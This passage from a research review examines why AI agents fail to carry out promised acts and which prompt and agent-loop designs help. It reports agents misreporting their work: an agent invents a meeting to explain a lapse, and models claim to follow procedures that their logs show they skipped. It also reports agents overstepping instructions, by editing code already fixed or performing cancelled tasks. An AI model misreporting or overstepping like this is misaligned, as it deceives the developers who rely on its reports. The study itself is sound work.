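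The best-described failure there is that the agents write records but don't put them to use. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, they write onboarding guides but don't direct new agents to them. They also write up lessons they have learned but don't return to them, and later learn the same lessons again. They can now search the Village's history, but this has not solved the problem.

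These cases show why Luna's handbook was of little use in storage. A search tool helps only if the agent has a reason to search, and an agent that has forgotten a rule may not realise there is anything to look for. They are not clear cases of broken promises, because a written lesson is an obligation only if it includes something the agents have undertaken to do.

### Striking cases and missing totals

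These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people reported them for being surprising or funny, and no one counted the decisions that Claudius and Luna announced and then carried out. Anthropic's employees also made some of the conditions unusually hard by trying to make Claudius misbehave. Andon Labs's business is testing AI systems, so it has the skill to find failures and a reason to publicise them.

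Agents can look more reliable in accounts of whole projects. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* concludes that the agents in the Village mostly stayed on target. The top performer was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that also ran Anthropic's first shop. Over 30 days, it set up a fundraising page, sent a press release and hosted a public question-and-answer session. The recap doesn't count promises either, but it shows that a model can have memorable lapses and still finish a good deal of work.

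Most articles about Luna repeat what Andon Labs said, so their number adds little evidence. Pirate Wires, a news site, visited the shop, where an employee who had worked there from the start confirmed the dismissal, but he could not have confirmed what was in Luna's memory while his colleague was arriving late.

The two shops do add evidence from ordinary work. After a conversation with a customer, Claudius announced the end of discount codes. Luna wrote its attendance policy to manage its own staff. Neither agent kept to its decision, though each had made it in the course of its work and not because of a compulsory diary like CivBench's.

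### Why an agent's explanation proves little

Asking an agent what went wrong after a lapse is risky because its explanation may be false. At the end of Claudius's confusion about being a person, its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team. There it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic reports that no such meeting took place, and says that it doesn't know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered.

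The explanation was coherent and fit the date. It was also in the agent's own notes, where an investigator might look to check its story. Notes can show what an agent could read later, but they don't prove that the events they describe happened. An investigator needs the log of messages and tool calls to establish that.

An agent's admission of fault needs the same caution. Claudius readily agreed with the employee who criticised its discounts, but its agreement was a poor guide to its behaviour. An agent accused of ignoring an instruction may just as readily say that it remembered the instruction and broke it. If the loop had already dropped the instruction from the prompt, that confession would be false, and a developer who believed it might try to make the agent more obedient when the real problem was its memory.

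## What prompts and instructions change

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest fix to try when an agent fails to carry out an obligation it knows about, since it needs no training or new code. But the same failure can have different causes. Claudius may have lost its note about discount codes or ignored it, and a firmer rule would help only if it ignored the note.

### Facts, rules and forms of reasoning

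A prompt can supply facts about the agent's situation, a rule to act on, or a form of reasoning to go through before each act. For the agent that promised to announce the end of a build, they might look like this:

| What the prompt supplies | Example | Failure it could repair |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "You run again only when the developer writes to you." | Promising something the agent can't do |
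| A rule | "When a build ends, message the developer before doing anything else." | Not knowing what the developer expects |
| A form of reasoning | "Before each action, state what you still owe and whether it is due." | Not noticing that the message is due |

Telling an agent facts helps only if it doesn't already have them, which may be why Tang and colleagues' paragraph about the runtime barely helped agents with a scheduler.

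The effect of a rule depends on its wording, so CivBench's softened playbook may have caused the skipped checks. The effect also depends on the rest of the conversation. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested 13 models on conversations in which the user asks for one behaviour, such as answering in a particular language, but the assistant's earlier replies show another. The models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%, so a rule that works with one model may do little with another. When an agent has edited code for hours without messaging anyone, its history similarly conflicts with its promise to send messages.

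### Agreeing to a procedure and taking a shortcut

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, a single-author preprint, tested whether agents follow instructions about how to do a job. In the main task, an agent has to check 50 files. It should open each one individually, but it also has a tool that processes them all in one batch. Shin defines

compliance gap = VCR − ACR

where VCR is the share of sessions in which the agent says it is following the procedure, and ACR is the share in which the log shows that it did. With the plainest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and complied in none, a gap of 100 percentage points.

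The six models date from 2024 and 2025. Each did ten sessions with each of four prompts, and the table shows the percentage of files they opened individually.

| Model | Plain request | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
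| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

The zeros are the paper's main result, but they may not show that the models broke an instruction. Shin gives the plain request only as "check these files", and a batch call is a reasonable way to do that. Mentioning a deadline raised individual reading from 0% to 75% on average, more than the explicit ban did (66%), even though a deadline gives the agent a reason to hurry. That would be odd if every prompt contained the same instruction. In over 90% of replies to the plain request, however, the models claimed to follow a procedure, which suggests that they had received one.

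The explicit-ban column is easier to interpret. Four of the models opened at least 90% of the files individually, so the ban changed their tool calls as well as their replies. GPT-4o and Llama mostly or entirely ignored it.

Shin also reports that a single mid-session correction fixed all 30 sessions that had begun with the plain request. The correction may have been the first clear statement of the rule, which would make this result less impressive. In another experiment, agents complied 26% of the time when the instruction appeared in a tool's description and 65% when it appeared in several places. Removing the batch tool raised the rate at which agents read files individually from 0% to 74.7% across three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini then read every file, but Llama read only 24% of them. Shin suggests that Llama has a built-in preference for delegating, but it had nothing left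 to delegate to and may just have stopped early.

A task with personal data provides better evidence that agents break clear instructions. Agents had to scan for personal data and mask it before analysing the material. There was no batch tool, so the only shortcut was to skip a step. Agents followed the sequence in 4% of cases, though they complied in 97% of cases when told to record a reason for each decision.

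Shin attributes this contrast to training that bases rewards on an agent's text and not its actions, and presents a proof that such training must produce a compliance gap. The argument shows that such a reward can't favour an agent that reads the files over one that only claims to have read them. But both agents would earn the same reward, so it doesn't follow that training will produce the second. The proof also doesn't apply to agents whose training rewards the results of their tool calls.

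Part of the contrast may have a simpler explanation, since agents complied more often when each step had to produce something the user would see. For example, when they had to report their findings on each file before moving on, average compliance was 63%, and only Llama stayed at zero. A developer could therefore ask for a detail that the agent can get only by performing the step, but would still have to check some of these details in case the agent invented them.

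Asking the agent to confirm that it followed the procedure would be much less useful. Nine people who saw only the replies barely agreed on which sessions were compliant (kappa 0.13), and by majority vote they identified none of the 15 that were.

*Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a forum post about whether agents stay within the law, similarly reports that instructions to comply improved the agents' scores, but not enough to keep them reliably within legal bounds.

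### Reflecting on the goal before each act

A prompt can also change how the agent reasons without adding a rule about the task. Many agents use ReAct (Yao et al., 2023), a method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee et al., 2025) keeps the alternation but changes what the agent writes.

| | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before each action | "first think about the current condition and plan for your future actions" | "first reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" |
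| Example, after finding a spray bottle that belongs on the toilet | "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it." | The agent notes that it is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle, and is closer to placing it on the toilet |

The change is meant to help agents that lose track of their situation. In one simulated science task, an agent had to boil lead. It saw the lead in a cup, planned to heat it in the foundry and went there without picking up the cup. When the researchers replaced its plan with a statement of where it was and what it had found, it picked up the cup.

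Kim and colleagues tested four models on 134 household tasks (ALFWorld), 211 science tasks (ScienceWorld) and 20 text adventure games (Jericho). These are the percentages that each model completed with ReAct and then with ReflAct:

| Model | Household tasks | Science tasks | Adventure games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 93.3 | 55.9 → 57.8 | 20 → 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 → 66.4 | 37.0 → 37.0 | 15 → 20 |
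| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 → 60.5 | 27.5 → 33.2 | 0 → 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 → 83.6 | 53.1 → 58.8 | 10 → 20 |

The paper reports improvements over ReAct of 36.4% for household tasks, 8.5% for science tasks and 38.1% for games. These are averages of each model's relative gain, and the science and game figures use partial credit instead of completed tasks. The household figure depends heavily on the smallest model, whose success rate doubled. The average household gain was about 14 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 70B gained only 2.3 points, or three tasks. In the games, each model's gain amounts to between one and three games.

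Part of ReflAct's gain on household tasks may come from reasoning more often. In the worked example included in the household prompts, the ReAct agent reasons before three of its six actions, while the ReflAct agent reflects before all six. In the science example, both agents write something before every action, and the gains on science tasks were much smaller.

More frequent writing can't be the whole explanation, because what the agent wrote also mattered. Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write different things before acting:

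| What the agent writes | Household tasks completed | Science tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about the next action (ReAct) | 29.1% | 27.5% |
| Its current state | 28.4% | 13.3% |
| The goal | 20.9% | 18.5% |
| State and goal | 29.9% | 24.6% |
| State, goal and next action | 39.6% | 25.6% |
| State in relation to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5% | 33.2% |

Repeating the goal therefore didn't help by itself. A plausible explanation is that an agent can write "I must tell the developer when the build ends" before every edit and still keep editing, but if it compares its state with its goal, it has to write that the build has ended and the developer doesn't know. However, the experimental comparison used only the smallest model.

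A single plan at the start worked about as well as ReAct for GPT-4o. It barely helped Llama 3.1 8B on the science tasks, where the model completed 14.7% of tasks with a plan and 14.2% with no reasoning. Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble retaining and following their initial plan, which is close to the reflection-action gap. Otherwise, their results provide little direct evidence about the gap, because they measure completed tasks and not how often agents did what they had written. In the example with the lead, the agent followed its plan, but the plan assumed that it was holding the cup.

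The researchers also measured how strongly written reasoning constrains the next action. They used entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more actions:

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

Here P(a) is the probability of action a. For Llama 3.1 8B on the household tasks, ReAct's reasoning lowered the average entropy from 1.23 to 0.30. With natural logarithms, that is roughly a drop from three or four equally likely actions to little more than one. The reasoning has this effect whether it is right or wrong, and both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B failed some tasks with ReAct that they completed without reasoning.

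All four models date from 2024, and no one appears to have published the same comparison on current frontier models. The benefit could be smaller for them, since many now reason before acting without being told to. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B also had a much smaller gap between listing a tool and using it than the instruct version did.

### When the right act is to do nothing

Telling agents to act more is a poor remedy when they often fail to act, as FixedBench shows. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix to each before the agent started. The agent received the original bug report, as it might if someone had fixed the bug without closing the report. The correct response was to leave the code alone, though the agent could still change tests, comments and documentation.

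Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found the same tendency in a smaller test of ten tasks, where all four models edited correct code in most of their 50 runs.

Gloaguen and colleagues then compared four prompts on two of the models. The table shows how often each agent correctly left the code alone.

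| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to edit code made both worse, although an agent that edits when told to is partly obeying. The paper's abstract attributes the improvement to instructions to reproduce the bug, but that instruction alone did not help Claude and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both agents improved only when the prompt also told them what to do if the bug was gone: "report that and don't make changes".

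Another model read Claude's logs and judged that Claude had recognised the bug as fixed in 79.5% of runs with the third prompt and 81.0% with the fourth. This suggests that the two prompts led to very different behaviour despite nearly the same knowledge. With the third prompt, Claude left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs, so in at least 14% it knew the bug was gone and changed the code anyway. This is a knowing-doing gap in which the agent does too much. The 14% figure is uncertain because the judge made mistakes. When the researchers checked it against human labels, about a fifth of the behaviours it reported were wrong, and it missed a quarter of those that people had found.

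More reasoning didn't help much. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct restraint rose from 61.5% at the lowest reasoning effort to 65.8% at the highest, a change well within the margin of error. In the main experiment, which also used the highest setting, the rate was 60.5%.

The fourth prompt did not measurably hurt performance on ordinary unfixed bugs, but it did when the code already contained an incorrect or incomplete fix. The researchers applied such fixes to 150 bugs, so the agent still had work to do. Given only the bug report, Claude wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the fourth prompt, the rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

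With either prompt, Claude was thus about as likely to leave half-repaired code alone as fully repaired code. The new wording made it more cautious but no better at telling whether the work was finished. The comparison isn't exact, because the half-repaired bugs were harder than average, and Claude fixed only 27.3% of them even in their original versions. Because these bugs were hard, the extra caution prevented few successful repairs. Claude's success rate on the half-repaired versions fell from 8.7% to 6.0%, a difference of about four bugs. The greater harm would be to a developer who believes a false report that the bug is gone.

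An instruction to always follow through on plans could make an agent carry out tasks that someone has already completed or cancelled. Forced heartbeats in PM-Bench had a similar effect. For the build, a safer instruction is to query the server, message the developer if the build has ended, and otherwise send nothing and check again later. This specifies the right action in both cases, though the agent still has to interpret the server's answer correctly.

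### Why prompts have less effect on required calls

Prompts have most reliably changed what agents say and when they hold back. In Tang and colleagues' tests, runtime facts reduced empty promises, and the directive card also led agents to decline more often. Coding agents made fewer edits when prompts allowed them to report that a bug was gone.

Required calls were harder to produce. The directive card barely changed the share of feasible promises that lacked the required call. In FixedBench, however, instructing Claude to reproduce the bug first raised the share of runs in which the judge found an attempt to do so before the first edit, from 42.5% to 70.0%. The judge found no such attempt in the other 30% of runs, despite the instruction.

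One likely reason is that an agent can obey a ban by leaving something out, whereas it has to make a required call at a particular moment, choosing it over everything else it could do. Mittal found a similar difference between banned words and required closing phrases.

The exceptions include the ban on batch reading, which made four of Shin's six models open nearly every file individually, and ReflAct, which led agents to choose better actions. Both prompts affected a decision that the agent was about to make anyway. None of these experiments tested a prompt on an obligation that requires the agent to interrupt other work, such as a promise to report on a build.

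The directive card consisted mostly of prohibitions, so it is also unclear whether a purely positive rule would work better. Researchers could give agents with a scheduler one instruction, such as "Whenever you promise something for later, schedule it in the same reply", and compare the results with those from the full card. They would also need to count the promises, in case the agents simply made fewer.

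## What changes to the loop achieve

With only a prompt, the model has to remember an obligation at the right moment while doing its other work. A developer can instead change the agent loop so that the program does some of this work. The smallest change gives the agent a ledger, which it still has to fill in and act on. Larger changes have the program maintain the ledger, wake the agent when a task is due, stop it from ending its turn with work outstanding, or perform the task without asking the model. Each change removes one chance for the model to fail but introduces a new kind of error, such as performing a task that somebody has already cancelled.

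### A loop that tracks obligations

The pseudocode below shows a loop that records an obligation, notices when it is due, checks that the act worked and closes the entry.

```
on promise(owner, act, condition):
    item = ledger.add(owner, act, condition, status = "open")
    scheduler.watch(item)

on trigger(item):
    if item.status != "open": stop
    if not holds(item.condition):
        scheduler.watch(item)
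        stop
    perform(item.act)
    if received(item): item.status = "done"
    else: item.status = "blocked"; tell(item.owner)

on cancellation(item, speaker):
    if may_release(speaker, item): item.status = "released"
    else: ask(item.owner)

on end_of_turn():
    for each item with status "open":
        if is_due(item) or not scheduler.watches(item):
            send the model back to deal with it (at most 3 times)
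```

For the developer's build, `holds` queries the build server, `perform` sends the message, and `received` looks for confirmation of delivery. The status check at the start of each trigger stops the agent from sending the message twice or sending it after the developer has written "never mind".

The program can run each of these functions itself or leave it to the model. It can query a build server with a line of code, but deciding whether a vague remark counts as a cancellation takes judgement. The loop starts when the model or a checker records a promise the model made in its reply. If neither records it, the ledger stays empty and the later steps never run.

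### A ledger that the agent keeps itself

In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a ledger in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the team's assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Someone may then cancel the request. After some unrelated messages, the chat shows an automated notice that the agenda is final. The assistant should then book the room only if the promise still stands.

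The assistant owes the booking to Alice, so only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from it. The assistant can make two opposite errors. It can book the room after Alice has cancelled, which the researchers call an override, or it can drop the booking because a colleague without the authority to release it told it to, which they call unauthorised release.

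In override, the reverse of the reflection-action gap, an agent carries out a promise after it has been cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge a cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday.") and then book the room a few turns later, once the agenda was final. When the person to whom it had made the promise cancelled directly, it still acted in 69% of runs.

Wei and colleagues gave five models one tool for adding promises to a ledger and another for changing their status to open, released, done or on hold. The loop showed the agent its ledger after every message. The researchers ran this with and without a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a request, which included an instruction to check with the requester if anyone else tried to cancel it.

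| Model | Override, without → with ledger | Net unauthorised release, without → with ledger | Accuracy, neither | Accuracy, ledger | Accuracy, policy | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 9% → 67% | 32% | 33% | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% → 4% | 11% → 55% | 36% | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 0% | 22% → 31% | 29% | 43% | 49% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 24% | −3% → 16% | 25% | 27% | 35% | 40% |
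| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 33% → 48% | 35% | 39% | 63% | 73% |

The override and release columns come from runs without the policy. The release figures subtract how often each model dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled, so they exclude forgetting and can be negative.

According to the paper's abstract, the ledger stops override in four of five models, but Qwen3.8-27B had almost none to begin with. In the three models where override fell sharply, unauthorised release rose. In Qwen3.5-9B, unauthorised release replaced override almost completely, and accuracy changed by one point. An agent that dropped every promise would never override anyone, so a low override rate alone doesn't show that a ledger makes an agent more reliable.

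The ledger entries explain the swap. Without the policy, Gemma recorded a release in 100% of the runs where someone entitled to cancel had done so, but also in 84% of the runs where the speaker had no authority to cancel, and it then followed its ledger. Llama recorded 97% of genuine releases but still carried out 24% of the released promises, which is a knowing-doing gap even with the correct status visible in the ledger.

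The policy reduced the false entries to 0% for GPT-6 Luna and 1% for Qwen3.8-27B, but only to 46% for Qwen3.5-9B. All five models were more accurate with the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone, though the confidence intervals overlap for all but GPT-6 Luna. A ledger seems to work best for a model that can apply the rule for updating it. GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers left out because it never overrode anyone, reached 81% with the policy alone.

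Outdated ledger entries can do harm. In another experiment, the program maintained the ledger using its own record of the episode. When the entry showed only the promise and the person it was for, Gemma's override rate rose from 53% to 74%, because the promise still appeared as open after Alice had cancelled. Adding an accurate status line lowered the rate to 32%.

The experiment is weaker evidence about promises that an agent forgets. The researchers wrote the opening ledger entry, so the agents never had to record the promise. They also don't report how often agents with a ledger dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled. Without a ledger, GPT-6 Luna did so in 36% of runs. All five models ran with extended reasoning off. Turning it on cut Gemma's override rate to 9% without a ledger, so a ledger may add less to models that reason before they act.

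### A memory that the program maintains

In PM-Bench, agents that rewrote their own short ledger raised fewer false alarms but did no better on tasks for a later day. Pro-Memory, a system by Bei and colleagues, moves more of the work out of the agent and into a controller, which maintains the list of intentions and can propose acts the agent has overlooked. The controller calls the same model as the agent, but with a fixed set of questions, and a program checks the format of the answers.

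It stores each intention as

m = ⟨id, g, c, ω, P⟩

where g is the objective, c is the condition for acting (if the evidence supplies one), ω says whether the intention applies once or repeatedly, and P lists the observations that support it. The entry doesn't name an action. For the build, the objective would be that the developer knows the result, and the system would choose how to tell them once the build had ended.

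At each step, the controller selects up to eight intentions that the new observation might affect and rereads the evidence for each. It then decides whether to act, wait, look up a missing fact, or mark the intention as satisfied or withdrawn. The reread evidence excludes the new observation, so one message can't both establish an intention and trigger it.

Meanwhile, the agent proposes its own actions as usual. The controller keeps the valid ones, adds its own if the interface has room for more, and reviews the combined list. The review can remove actions but can't add new ones. After the agent issues the action for a one-off intention, the controller removes that intention from the list of intentions.

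Bei and colleagues compared the system with six other forms of memory on PM-Bench and ProactiveBench. In ProactiveBench, an agent watches someone code or write and decides when to offer help, and a separate model judges whether the user would have welcomed each decision.

| Model | PM-Bench: no memory | Best other memory | Pro-Memory | ProactiveBench: no memory | Best other memory | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
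| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 17.2 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 51.0 | 38.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 55.8 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 76.2 | 47.2 | 66.3 | 76.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

The scores are Set-F1 for PM-Bench and F1 for ProactiveBench. Both account for misses and false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on PM-Bench, the agent completed 57 of 81 tasks on time, compared with 35 without memory, and its false alarms fell from 18 to 8.

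Some of Pro-Memory's lead comes from information that the other systems lacked. An optional component used the benchmark's evaluations after each simulated day to generate advice for later days. The PM-Bench scores for both Claude models and all the ProactiveBench scores were obtained with this component. In repeated runs with three models, Pro-Memory's average lead over the best alternative on PM-Bench was 3.9 points with this feedback and 1.9 without it. On ProactiveBench, the feedback made almost no difference, and the lead without it was 11.5 points.

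The ablations suggest that much of Pro-Memory's gain may come from checking each proposed act against the relevant evidence before the agent performs it, and that storing the intentions is not the main source. Pro-Memory's total gain over no memory was 24 to 28 points for the Claude models. Deleting all pending intentions at every new event lowered each model's PM-Bench score by only about two points, perhaps because the agent could still consult its own history. Replacing the evidence linked to each intention with whatever was most recent lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 8.5 points and more than doubled its false alarms.

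The controller also has to delete obligations. In one PM-Bench example, an instruction cancelled a call to an insurance desk. Pro-Memory dropped the intention, and the agent stayed silent at the original time. With A-Mem, a system that retrieves related notes, the agent later proposed the cancelled call again.

The extra checks use many tokens. A full PM-Bench run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 1.61 million, or about 20,000 per step, though the strongest rival used 28% more. False alarms also remained common when nobody had asked for help. On ProactiveBench, the judge rejected 32% to 44% of the offers made by agents using Pro-Memory.

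### Waking the agent

A ledger or controller can help an agent whose turn has ended only if something starts the loop again. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, the personal agent that lost its instruction in a user's real inbox, restarts the loop. A heartbeat starts a turn every 30 minutes by default and prompts the agent to read a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed code and the loop sends the user nothing. A scheduled job runs at a chosen time and can use a separate session that doesn't include the main conversation.

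*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes one deployed agent's guidance to use scheduled jobs for exact times and one-off reminders, and heartbeats for batches of checks that don't need exact timing, such as email and calendar. For the developer's build, a heartbeat could report the result half an hour late. A scheduled job in a separate session would be punctual but would have only the information in the agent's note, so "check the build" would be ambiguous if two builds were running.

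PM-Bench's forced heartbeats caused many false alarms, but Liu and Gabriel specified that the heartbeats were "NOT aligned to cue times". The result is therefore evidence against periodic nudges. A job scheduled for when a task falls due might cause far fewer false alarms.

Every wake-up also uses a model call, even when there is nothing to do. At OpenClaw's default interval, that means 48 calls a day. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that limits an agent to 20 self-started cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour by default. Once the agent reaches either limit, the scheduler skips jobs until the hour is over. This prevents runaway costs but could delay a reminder the agent had promised for that hour.

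Scheduled jobs can also keep running after they are no longer needed. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companion agents, found one whose prompt includes an instruction to end obsolete background runs without notifying the user. The model still has to recognise that a run is obsolete. A status check in code would detect this without a model call, provided that someone had recorded the cancellation.

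These accounts are based on documentation, prompts and source code. They describe how the schedulers should behave but don't show that agents with schedulers keep more promises. The closest measurement is Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which a simulated scheduler helped but some agents failed to call it.

*ReLiveGym* (2026) lets researchers compare wake-up mechanisms over weeks of replayed events. An agent can sleep for a chosen period, set a watcher that wakes it when certain news arrives, or manage its own scheduled jobs. All three let it wake at any moment, so differences in performance should reflect how well agents use each one.

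### Checking before the turn ends

When an agent announces an act but doesn't make the call, the loop could hold off returning control until the act appears in the log. Tang and colleagues' checker only had the model reword its reply, whereas this check would send the model back to make the missing call.

*openJiuwen* (2026), which describes a framework for coding agents, includes an end-of-task check called Goal Mode. After each attempt, an evaluator returns one of three verdicts: continue, complete or blocked. The loop stops at attempt

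T = inf{t : Φ_t ≠ continue or g_t = 1}

where Φ_t is the verdict and g_t equals 1 if the agent has reached a limit on attempts, time or resources. In words, the loop stops at the earliest attempt that either gets a verdict other than "continue" or hits a limit.

The "blocked" verdict lets the agent stop without making up a result. Without that option, an agent whose build server is down has to invent an answer or keep trying until it reaches the step limit. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examines coding agents that run into such faults, and its submission tool lets them mark their work as unverified. Evidence of a fault appeared after an average of 7.5 steps and the limit was 80, so an agent that never gave up could waste more than 70 steps.

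Goal Mode can rely on the acting agent's own report, on a separate evaluator, or on both. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) suggests that simple code may do better than either. The study concerns the opposite fault, in which coding agents keep working after fixing a bug. Costs fell by 8.4% when agents were told to submit once the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. An external rule that counted passing tests saved another 36%.

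The agents were poor judges of whether they had finished. When a test first passed, the researchers asked the agent whether it would submit now, and it said yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue, its fix already passed the hidden tests. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the bug report, the fix and the test result, did better but still saved less than the rule (32.5% against 54.2% in one setup). Both reduced performance by a similar small amount.

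Those savings come from stopping agents sooner, so they don't show how many missing acts an end-of-turn check would recover. They do suggest that the check should look for the messaging call in the log before asking the model whether it has told the developer. A controlled test would run the same agents with and without the check and count the missing acts it recovered, the extra calls it used and the unnecessary acts it caused. The needless edits in FixedBench are a reason to expect some unnecessary acts.

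### Overruling the model's decision

An end-of-turn check still returns the work to the model. A loop can also override the model's decision about whether to act. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared overriding the decision with only telling the model about its weaknesses.

Sixteen models took tests in eight areas, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, which identified the areas where each was weak. They then worked on tasks with two parts from different areas. For each part, a model could answer alone, use a tool or pass the question on. Wang defined the confident failure rate as

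CFR = (weak-area parts answered alone and wrong) / (all weak-area parts)

| Change | Mean confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own test scores | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to use them | 51.4% |
| A router enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

The scores alone made no measurable difference. Adding the instruction produced a statistically significant drop of 9 points, although Wang concludes that only the external constraint is effective. The router had a much larger effect, a 76% reduction, which is the paper's headline result.

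Much of that reduction follows from the definition, under which passing a question on or escalating it never counts as a failure. A router that stops a model from answering in its weak areas must lower the rate, even if nobody else can answer the questions. In a separate analysis, Wang's router escalated every weak-area part, which amounted to 48.4% of all parts on average, and the rate fell to zero. A router that chose the areas at random would also score zero if Wang measured failures only in those areas.

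Wang also compared the router with one that escalated the same share of parts based on the model's confidence, which left a rate of 31.7%. The comparison favours Wang's router because the confidence-based one spread its escalations over all areas, while the measure covers only the weak ones. Escalating 48.4% of parts at random would have left a rate of about 33%, so the result mainly shows that the confidence scores were nearly useless for choosing what to escalate.

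Figures for the whole system are a fairer measure. With the router, models handled 45.7% of parts alone, down from 89.8%, and their accuracy on those parts rose from 36% to 46%, so the router did leave them with questions they were better at. Wang also reports that overall success rose from 42.6% to 75.3%, but this assumes that every escalated question gets a correct answer.

In a sample of 540 escalated questions, the people and tools that received them were right only 50.2% of the time. At about that accuracy, the router raises overall success from 37% to 47%. Sending a random half of the questions to the same people and tools would have gained about 6 of those 10 points. The router also makes extra work for other people, because 38.7% of the escalations were for questions the model would not have failed.

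The headline reduction is somewhat uncertain because failed requests to the models removed 28% of the records in this experiment. If the missing answers count as wrong, the reduction falls to about 56%. The result is also weak evidence about promises, because a router can prevent a bad act by blocking a call, but blocking can't produce a message that the model forgot to send.

### Code that acts and checks the result

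When a model omits a required act, the program needs code that can perform it. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent with four kinds of scheduled task. The simplest sends a prewritten message at a set time without calling the model, and the most elaborate runs the full agent. A reminder to pay the rent suits the simplest kind because sending it requires no judgement. The model may still set the wrong date, but sending the message no longer depends on the model. The code can't check whether the user has already paid, so it will send the reminder anyway unless someone cancels it.

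Code can also verify an act without relying on the agent's report. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, had pairs of agents cooperate in the game Minecraft. In one task, agent A hands over planks and agent B turns them into a crafting table. The agents agree on who does what, and a program then carries out the plan using ready-made skills. The agreement creates two obligations:

C(A, B, ⊤, H) and C(B, A, H, T)

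C(d, c, p, q) means that agent d owes agent c the outcome q once p holds. A owes B the delivery of the planks, H, unconditionally, which is written C(A, B, ⊤, H) because ⊤ is always true. B owes A the finished table, T, once the delivery has taken place, which is written C(B, A, H, T). The program checks B's inventory to decide whether the delivery has taken place. If A claimed to have handed over the planks but had not, A's obligation would stay open and B's would not begin. The program logs B's receipt of the planks as an event, so evidence of the delivery remains after B uses them up.

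Zhu and colleagues check separately whether the agents fulfilled their agreement and whether the agreement suited the original task. In runs where a model had to choose the plan from a written description and code performed the acts, 2,198 attempts failed after the agents had agreed. In 2,181 of these, the agents fulfilled an agreement that was wrong for the task. The other 17 failed during execution.

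These agents worked in an unchanging world with reliable messages and a fixed set of skills, which makes execution unusually easy. The main experiments also compare ways of communicating rather than runs with and without the receipt check, so they don't show how many false reports the check would catch.

Many of an agent's promises are also harder to check than planks in an inventory. In the build example, the messaging service can confirm delivery, which is better evidence than the agent's "I've let you know". But the developer may not have read the message, and asking them to confirm every one would soon annoy them.
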